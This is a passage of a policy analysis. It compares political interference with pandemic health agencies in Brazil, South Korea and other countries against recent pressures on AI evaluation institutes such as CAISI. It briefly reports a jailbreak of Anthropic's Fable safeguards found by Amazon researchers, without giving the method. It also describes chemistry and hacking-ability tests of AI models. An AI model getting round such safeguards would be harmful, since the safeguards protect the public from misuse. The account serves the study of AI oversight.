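Bolsonaro had particular contempt for CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine that a rival, the governor of São Paulo, was promoting. In October 2020 he canceled his own health minister's plan to buy it. In November Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, suspended the CoronaVac trial after a volunteer's death that turned out to be unrelated to the vaccine. Bolsonaro celebrated the suspension as a victory, and many people concluded that he had captured the agency. Anvisa let the trial resume two days after suspending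 it. That December, half of the Brazilians in a Datafolha poll said they would refuse a Chinese vaccine.

On January 17, 2021, the directors of Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, voted unanimously in a live broadcast to authorize the CoronaVac and AstraZeneca vaccines for emergency use. They cited the lack of any alternative treatment as one reason, which amounted to rejecting chloroquine. President Bolsonaro had nominated all five directors, including the agency's head, Antonio Barra Torres, a retired admiral who had joined him at a rally early in the pandemic. Barra Torres later told a Senate inquiry that he had refused a proposal to change chloroquine's official label to cover COVID-19. The FDA's leaders were in a similar position in March 2020 and gave hydroxychloroquine an emergency authorization within two days.

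The directors of Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, came under attack for acting independently in December 2021, when the agency authorized Pfizer's vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. President Jair Bolsonaro said he wanted to publish the names of those responsible. Staff had already received death threats over the decision. They received more after his remark, and the agency asked for police protection. When Bolsonaro then asked what interests lay behind the approval, Anvisa's head, Antonio Barra Torres, challenged him in an open letter to order an investigation or withdraw the remark. Barra Torres kept his job and served out his term. In a January 2022 Datafolha poll, 79 percent of Brazilians supported vaccinating children of that age.

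Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, could only decide which products were allowed. The health ministry bought and distributed the vaccines, and it delayed children's doses for weeks by holding a public consultation. Brazil had recorded about 700,000 COVID-19 deaths by early 2023, many of them in the months when the government was slow to buy vaccines.

### South Korea's promotion of its agency

In 2015, South Korea had a failure somewhat like that of CDC's test kits. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, spread through its hospitals and killed 38 people, and the government at first refused to name the hospitals. Afterward the country changed its laws to allow quick authorization of companies' new tests in an emergency and to require more openness about outbreaks. In late January 2020, when South Korea had only a few known cases, its disease control center asked companies to develop coronavirus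 tests. Regulators authorized the first in early February, while CDC's kits were failing.

The center's director, Jeong Eun-kyeong, gave many of the daily briefings herself. In a late February 2020 survey by Seoul National University, about 81 percent of respondents trusted the center, while only about half trusted the president's office. Many South Koreans evidently judged the agency separately from the president it served.

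The government rewarded the center with more autonomy. In September 2020 the center became the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency, led by Jeong, with about 1,500 posts and control over its own budget and staffing. An earlier plan would have moved its main research institute to the health ministry. Scientists objected that this would improve the agency's title but reduce its expertise, and President Moon Jae-in ordered the plan rewritten.

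The president can still dismiss the agency's head at will. Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who had accused Moon of letting politics guide the response, replaced Jeong in an ordinary change of leadership when he took office in May 2022. Her successor, an infectious disease specialist, resigned within months in a controversy over her shareholdings. Jeong returned in 2025 as health minister under the next president.

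### Comparing the cases

The table compares the six countries with the United States. Death figures are rounded counts of confirmed COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Countries differed in how they tested and counted deaths, so only large differences are informative.

| Country | Agency's legal position | Who usually announced decisions | Party division | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
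| United States | CDC inside a department, director removable at will | President and White House task force, governors | Very high | 1,050 |
| Britain | PHE inside a department | Ministers, with scientists beside them | Low | 1,100 |
| Germany | RKI under ministry supervision | Chancellor and state leaders | Moderate, strongest in the AfD | 400 |
| Sweden | Shielded from ministerial orders | Agency experts | Moderate | 900 |
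| Denmark | Under the health ministry | Prime minister, with agency heads | Low | 200 |
| Brazil | Anvisa's directors have fixed terms | Anvisa on vaccines, president and governors on the rest | Very high | 900 |
| South Korea | Under a ministry, then a separate agency | Agency head and ministers | Moderate | Under 20 |

This comparison cannot isolate a cause. It covers only a few countries, which differ in dozens of ways and were chosen partly because their stories are well known. South Korea, for example, had recent experience of MERS, strict border checks and widespread mask use, any of which might explain its low death toll better than its agency's legal position does. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations.

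Legal independence didn't guarantee good results, since Sweden's agency had it and Denmark's did not. It seems instead to have protected an agency's ability to make decisions its government disliked. The best evidence comes from Brazil, where the health ministry and Anvisa, the drug regulator, faced the same president in the same epidemic and only the ministry gave way. This isn't a clean test, because Anvisa also had legal duties to the vaccine makers. Such duties partly explain why the FDA, whose commissioner has no fixed term, held firm on its vaccine standards in 2020.

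Poor early performance did not by itself turn an agency into a partisan target either. Britain's death rate in 2020 was about as high as America's, and its agency had failed at testing, yet Labour and Conservative voters did not split along party lines over vaccines. High trust between citizens also can't have been essential to a good response. In the World Values Survey's most recent round, about 74 percent of Danes said most people can be trusted, but only about 33 percent of South Koreans did, slightly fewer than in the United States.

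Party divisions were deepest in the United States and Brazil, the two countries whose presidents publicly attacked their own health officials. The seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues found that party messengers also divided opinion in Britain, Sweden, South Korea and Brazil. Americans were therefore probably not unusual in being open to such cues, but their leaders gave them more. Trump and Bolsonaro may also have been responding to voters who already distrusted experts. A hostile president doesn't always persuade his country, though. About nine in ten Brazilian adults had received at least one vaccine dose by late 2021.

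Nearly all health agencies shared some of CDC's troubles. Germany's RKI also advised against masks for the general public in February 2020, then reversed itself in April, and all of these agencies had to change their advice as they learned more. Other troubles were avoidable, because at least one comparable country avoided them. South Korea had working commercial tests in February, Denmark gave its legislature a veto without preventing its health officials from acting, and Brazil's president could not fire the head of the agency that defied him.

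## AI evaluation institutes and the politics around them

Governments set up the first AI evaluation institutes in 2023, and no crisis on the scale of the pandemic has tested them yet. But politicians have already intervened in the work of the American institute, CAISI. In 2026 it lost two directors, had to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and had little visible influence when the government forced a company to take two models offline.

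### From access to a report

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that made it provides access. American companies give access under voluntary agreements, which also let CAISI keep assessing a model after release and do related research, according to Axios. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI invites companies to give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

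Thirty days is a short time, and companies want to launch quickly. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, expects any check required before release to be rushed. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a release is coming. This would also cover unreleased models, which companies can misuse and thieves can steal.

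Testers want to know what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent harmful use. To test hacking ability, they can give the model software with flaws and see whether it finds and exploits them. In chemistry and biology, they try to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows.

One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the American center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its 600 questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same procedure can make a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which typically got about half of the questions right, while the best got about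 two-thirds. Models often answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

A score like this doesn't settle whether a model is safe to release. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly might still be of little use to a beginner in a real laboratory, or it might supply the one step the beginner was missing. Someone also has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable in return for a better research tool, and that decision is partly political.

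The developer needs the results early, while it can still fix what the testers find. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That suggests the British testers are better at finding vulnerabilities, although CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies didn't mention. Other government agencies can also see the results, and the public sees whatever the government lets the institute publish.

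CAISI's test results do not determine whether a company can release a model or an official can restrict it. CAISI has influence only if people read its findings and believe them, so losing the right to publish would weaken it more than it would weaken the FDA.

### CAISI until May 2026

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. The institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. After Trump returned to office, observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

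The institute's work changed less after the renaming than that statement suggested. CAISI continued to test American models, and in September 2025 and May 2026 it published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also kept respected researchers, including Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center, and removed him four days later. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided, while Burns was still being brought on board, to go in a different direction. The department gave no reason, so its account doesn't really conflict with Transformer's.

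Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused a Pentagon contract allowing any lawful use of its models because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American business.

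Burns would have been testing his recent employer's products, which was a reasonable objection to him, but the department's statement didn't mention a conflict of interest. If Transformer is right, the White House treated a job at Anthropic much as it might have treated a job on a Democratic campaign. That would seriously handicap any such institute, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few companies.

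Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had relevant experience, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios reported that by the time CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, it had renegotiated the older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI plan. Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explaining why.

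### The order to stop publishing

Trump's executive order of June 2 gave much of the testing of AI models' hacking abilities to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring those abilities, and to decide which models were capable enough to fall under the new process. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

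A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

The officials said they were worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is a good reason for some secrecy. An attacker could learn from a detailed assessment which model is best at breaking into a power company, or which safeguard to work around. CAISI could also hardly work closely with the NSA if it published everything it learned.

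That argument is a much better reason to cut dangerous details from reports than to withhold every report. UK AISI tests for the same abilities and still publishes some of its results. The case for withholding reports is particularly weak for DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them and Chinese intelligence can presumably study them without CAISI's help.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar point in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Senator Budd's office (2026) published the letter on June 26. In it, Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and for warning businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws. He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies build better tests. He supported the NSA's new role and accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure,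 asking only that CAISI keep its own role and publish "to the extent possible". Because Budd belongs to the president's party, his letter is also a sign that attitudes to CAISI hadn't yet divided along party lines.

The halt counts as political interference under the broader of GAO's two definitions, though nobody has shown the intent that the narrower one requires. It was also more sweeping than anything the Trump White House did to CDC's weekly bulletin in 2020.

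The government's explanation has become less convincing with time. The pause was supposed to last while officials implemented the executive order. In August, they finished the testing framework the order called for, and members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The center still wasn't publishing its research as of November 8, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. Scale published its DualChem results in late October, so the public could read a company's findings on chemical risks but not the government's assessments.

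### How the government forced Mythos and Fable offline

Three days after news of the publication halt, the government made its most drastic intervention so far in the release of an AI model. It began with Anthropic's Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. In April Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies so that they could fix their systems before attackers gained similar capabilities. The administration later approved 111 more organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50, including, according to *The Washington Post*, a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls.

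On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards against its use in hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

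Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m., according to the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could produce the same information. Shortly after 5 p.m., Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic had taken both offline by 10 p.m.

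The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular product. The letter worked as a ban because American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in California. Anthropic had no good way to check its users' nationality, and many of its own employees were foreign.

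The letter relied on a power over emerging technologies that Congress had granted in 2018, and an export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. Others doubted that the power applied, because people use these models remotely rather than having them shipped. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government didn't publish the letter.

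Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. An official source told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the jailbreak seriously and fixing it or pausing access. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic.

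The fear of Mythos was genuine. The NSA feared the model before Amazon called, and Anthropic itself had held it back as too dangerous for general release. But a 90-minute deadline left no time for independent experts to check whether the jailbreak made Fable much more dangerous than models already available, which is the kind of question the government's evaluation institute exists to answer.

### What CAISI contributed

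Accounts of the center's role differ. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but that their results had little effect on the decision. In this account, the outcome depended on who had influence with the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a similar scene the following week, with Lutnick discussing access to AI models with other governments at the G7 summit, Bessent and Cairncross arguing over how involved the Treasury should be, and Fall holding technical meetings in Washington.

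Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's responsibility. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

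Kessler's answer would make CAISI central to the decision. It fits badly with what Anthropic wrote when Fable came back. The company had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the ban. (The two positions are not strictly contradictory. Strong safeguards can have one bad hole, and Lutnick's letter was about who might obtain the models as well as what the models could do.)

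The publication halt makes this impossible to resolve, because the public knows about CAISI's tests of Fable only from an official defending the ban and a company selling the model.

On June 26, the day Budd sent his letter, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Soon afterward he withdrew the controls on both models. The part of his statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* cited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau and didn't mention CAISI.

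The evidence that the ban was revenge on Anthropic for the earlier feud is mixed. Bessent, who took Amazon's complaint, was among the officials who pressed the Commerce Department to restore access, and the government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The better-supported criticism is that no procedure connected the testing to the decision. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research group FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc". Companies that want a rival's model restricted have therefore learned to complain to a cabinet member rather than send evidence to CAISI.

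The episode also made testing less voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the June order. That threat may well bring CAISI more models to test, but Lutnick and Kessler control its use.

### A secret framework and a new name

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department hadn't said so when it announced him as the next director in April. Arvind Raman, who had just become director of NIST, took on the job as well. The department promised a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in November.

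In August the administration briefed a handful of companies on its new framework for voluntary testing and told them it would not publish the framework. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that missed the meeting might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. Testers have to keep their questions secret for the tests to work, but it's much harder to see why the rules for submitting a model should be secret, especially when the government hopes that companies will choose to follow them.

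The center's new name that autumn, CAISSI, included "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. In early October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is to coordinate federal AI policy. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority.

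A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. It added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the center. That would have been around April, so Cairncross may already have been helping to manage CAISI when he told it to stop publishing in June.

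The Associated Press investigation of November 8 describes a looser arrangement, in which officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. The two reports may describe the same change from different perspectives. Critics of the change worried that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry.

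An institute with no legal powers needs influential people to listen to it, and supporters argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the center's leaders closer to the decisions. The events of June support this argument, because CAISI's separation from the White House didn't protect it from the publication halt and left Fall out of important conversations.

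CAISI needs influence so that its findings can affect decisions, but the new arrangement could easily let decision-makers influence its findings instead. The center's officials would report to one of the people who stopped its publications. An informal arrangement is also the hardest to check, because there may be no written order for Congress or an auditor to examine later. The change would look much better if the government had resumed publication at the same time.

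### Reconciling the budget figures

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because some count money it has and others count money proposed in legislation. Congress appropriated $10 million for 2026. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology, so it has about $15 million to spend in 2026. The larger figures come from proposed legislation that had not passed. One bill would authorize $20 million, and a discussion draft included $100 million.

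This also explains why the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding. The Associated Press uses $10 million for CAISI, and Transformer uses $15 million. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million, roughly the value of £66 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to CAISI's long-term funding, since the loan runs out.

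### Britain's institute

UK AISI is a more successful version of the same design. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed CAISI, Labour changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons and would not work on bias or free speech. Removing "safety" from an institute's name therefore does not by itself show that a government means to weaken it.

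The UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart, and its senior staff have closer ties to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in mid-2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and advises other regulators. Transformer judges that it has more influence across government than CAISI does.

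This is the best evidence that an institute can be close to its government and still publish, but it doesn't prove that the arrangement is safe. No British government has yet had a public fight with a leading AI company over one of the institute's findings. Most frontier developers are American, so an embarrassing finding seldom hurts a British company or its political allies. Ministers could also reorganize or abolish the institute, as they did Public Health England.

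### The European AI Office

The European Union chose a regulator, the AI Office, which opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office oversees the general-purpose models covered by the EU's AI Act. The act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike FDA, it doesn't have to approve a product before people can use it. But it has much more power than CAISI or UK AISI, and a company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Anthropic complained that the June ban lacked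 a transparent legal process of this kind.

The AI Office is also exposed to politics, though in a different way. No single head of government can dismiss its staff or tell it to stop publishing, because the Commission answers to the European Parliament and the commissioners come from all 27 countries. A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the office about a dangerous model, which makes it harder for officials to ignore a risk quietly. But the office isn't independent of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it would fine are based. American officials have attacked Europe's technology rules for years. A commissioner who wants a tariff agreement might delay a case against an American company, even if the office's testers have done their work well.

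## Which parts of the pandemic experience carry over to AI evaluators

The health agencies' five problems had different causes, so they don't all threaten AI evaluators equally. Interference and takeover required little more than a chain of command, which government AI testers also have. The split in public trust and the new legal limits came largely from millions of people whose daily lives health decisions affected, and AI testing has affected almost nobody in that way.

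### Interference

In 2020, officials could usually interfere with a CDC document they disliked if someone who answered to them had to approve it before publication. This was true of the guidance on CDC's website. The weekly bulletin mostly escaped interference because career editors controlled its text. CAISI's model assessments are in the same position as the guidance, and a single instruction stopped them all in June 2026.

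Interference with AI testing is also harder to detect. Thousands of doctors and local health departments could see the epidemic, so false statements about it were usually challenged soon. Only the developer and a few testers see an unreleased model, and some of what they learn has to stay secret. An official who wants to soften a finding may be protecting a company, worrying about China or withholding details that hackers could use, and outsiders will struggle to tell which. The best existing check is probably UK AISI, which tests many of the same models and which American officials can't order to stop publishing.

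### Errors that few people can check

The CDC made many of its mistakes because little was known about the virus and people wanted simple advice immediately. AI evaluators would face much the same problem in a crisis, and the science of testing frontier models is far younger than epidemiology.

The CDC lost trust over its errors partly because people could see them. Someone who had heard that vaccinated people don't carry the virus could watch a vaccinated friend catch it. Almost nobody can tell whether an assessment of a model's hacking ability is right. An evaluator could therefore make several mistakes without losing public trust, then lose a great deal of it at once if it had reassured everyone about a model that someone later used in an attack.

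Few people outside AI companies and other government agencies can check an AI evaluator's findings. If a developer's engineers find that an institute has exaggerated a danger or missed an obvious one, the company will take the institute's next finding less seriously, and may stop cooperating where testing is voluntary. For now, losing the respect of a few hundred specialists is a bigger risk for an evaluator than losing the public's trust.

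### Opinion on AI by party

Trust in the CDC split by party when the agency was well known, its advice affected daily life, and party leaders gave their supporters opposite signals about it. AI evaluators aren't yet well known, and their advice doesn't yet affect daily life. CAISI has testing agreements with five companies, and few voters are likely to have an opinion of it.

People do react when AI affects them directly. A new data center nearby is about the closest equivalent in AI policy to a closed school, and opposition to such centers has grown in both parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same adults, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent overall, from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats, and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Over the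 same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI hardly changed.

Polls find more agreement on AI regulation than on the CDC. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive polling project, but the Annenberg survey found similar results with a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults taken in late September. The last row below comes from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

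| View | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | not given | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | counted with the party they lean toward | 61% |

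The widest gap between the parties in this table is 22 points, compared with 46 points in Gallup's 2024 ratings of the CDC. Testing itself also has support in both parties. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a test designed by the government.

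People can agree about a danger and still disagree about whether to trust the officials responsible for managing it. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, the gap had reversed, to 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. The partisan gap in trust in the CDC reversed in the same way after 2025, but the swing was much larger. Confidence in AI companies also fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans, so some of the shift in confidence in the government may reflect how close people think the administration is to the industry.

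The broad agreement on regulation protects AI evaluators less than it seems to, because the CDC had similar support from both parties in 2019 and soon lost the support of most Republicans. AI is also becoming a bigger political issue. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 21 percent in October 2026.

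If a partisan split comes, it may well start with competition with China. In a Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were divided over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. The AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but they disagreed about how much priority to give competition with other countries. A report that an American model is dangerous could therefore start an argument about China that has little to do with whether the tests were sound.

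Neither party has a clear advantage on AI, although the polls differ. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Fox News (2026) reported a 51 to 46 percent split in the Democrats' favor that April, with nearly everyone picking a side. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September, found a significant Democratic advantage. The AP-NORC result seems the most informative because respondents could say they trusted neither party.

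Politicians are also sending mixed signals, which makes it harder for voters to follow their party:

- Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor who has tried to end Florida's vaccine mandates, has called for state rules on AI and opposed Trump's efforts to override them.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 to propose compulsory federal testing of advanced models before release.
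- Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a major AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) reports that he then signed seven bills meant to make data centers pay their own way, after vetoing earlier measures.

Trump and his allies also praised the CDC in early 2020 before turning on it. Mixed signals can last for years, but a single prominent leader can end them within a few weeks.

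### Legal limits that came first

Legislators limited public health agencies' powers after officials had used them. Most AI evaluators have hardly any powers to limit, but some legislators have already begun to restrict future AI rules.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act*, passed in April 2025, was the first "right to compute" law. It treats the use of computers and software, including AI, as part of the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. Any government action that infringes those rights by restricting lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the strict standard that the US Supreme Court applied to California's limits on worship at home. The act defines government action to include a "test" and a "permit", so a Montana agency that wanted to test a model before anyone could run it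 in the state would probably have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

The act's list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes. It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, but the list is open-ended, and a judge would very likely accept preventing them too. An earlier title of the bill mentioned "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The final version requires only a risk management policy, which the operator can write after the system is running. The act applies to state and local government and doesn't change federal law, so it doesn't affect CAISI.

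The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, thought other states had produced "a lot of very bad AI legislation", according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. Such bills share some backers with the limits on health powers. KHN traced ALEC's model text in dozens of health bills, and ALEC's advocacy arm campaigned for a similar bill in New Hampshire. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* warns that many of the new state laws will micromanage developers and help China.

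But right-to-compute laws have spread slowly. New Hampshire's bill went to further study (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026), and a proposed constitutional amendment there failed in January 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *New Hampshire General Court Constitutional Amendment 6*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* lists bills in Ohio and South Dakota and one in Idaho that stalled in committee. When ALEC Action made its case in New Hampshire, Montana was still the only state with such a law. By contrast, 21 states limited emergency health orders in less than a year and a half. Support for the right to compute has come mostly from think tanks and enthusiasts, rather than from the kind of angry voters who backed the pandemic laws.

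Washington has tried to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data centers. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) finds that state legislators then moved toward those subjects, and that the parties agreed more often on AI bills. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may have steered legislators away from other subjects, such as the safety of frontier models.

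Preemption of state AI laws would also make CAISI's decisions matter more. When the White House weakened CDC's guidance, governors could still set stricter rules, and states later created alternatives to the agency's vaccine advice. If states can't regulate frontier models, Americans will depend much more on what the federal government decides to test and disclose.

The major questions doctrine would matter if a federal agency tried to control frontier models without a new law. If the Commerce Department required companies to get a license before releasing one, it would need clear permission from Congress, because control over a product that most adults use would surely count as a vast power. NIST's statutes fall far short of that, since they mainly let it do research and develop voluntary standards. The department might instead rely on its export control law, as it did against Anthropic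 in June 2026. Justice Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine doesn't ordinarily apply to national security and foreign affairs.

A narrower rule would have a better chance in court. In 2022 the Court allowed the health secretary's vaccine mandate as a condition of federal funding, so an agency could probably require tests of models that the government buys. The doctrine doesn't restrict voluntary testing, and Congress can explicitly grant a licensing power if it has the votes.

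### Takeover

The takeover of the CDC required a president who could dismiss its leaders, supporters who didn't mind, and replacements with different ideas. CAISI's director is at least as easy to dismiss, since neither a fixed term nor a Senate vote protects the position. The president also doesn't need voters to distrust CAISI, because hardly any of them would notice a change.

The pandemic had given Kennedy a supply of well-known CDC critics to choose from as replacements. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models, however, comes from a few companies, so a government that wanted a friendlier institute might end up putting a company's allies in charge. That would be a takeover by industry, and it wouldn't necessarily follow party lines.

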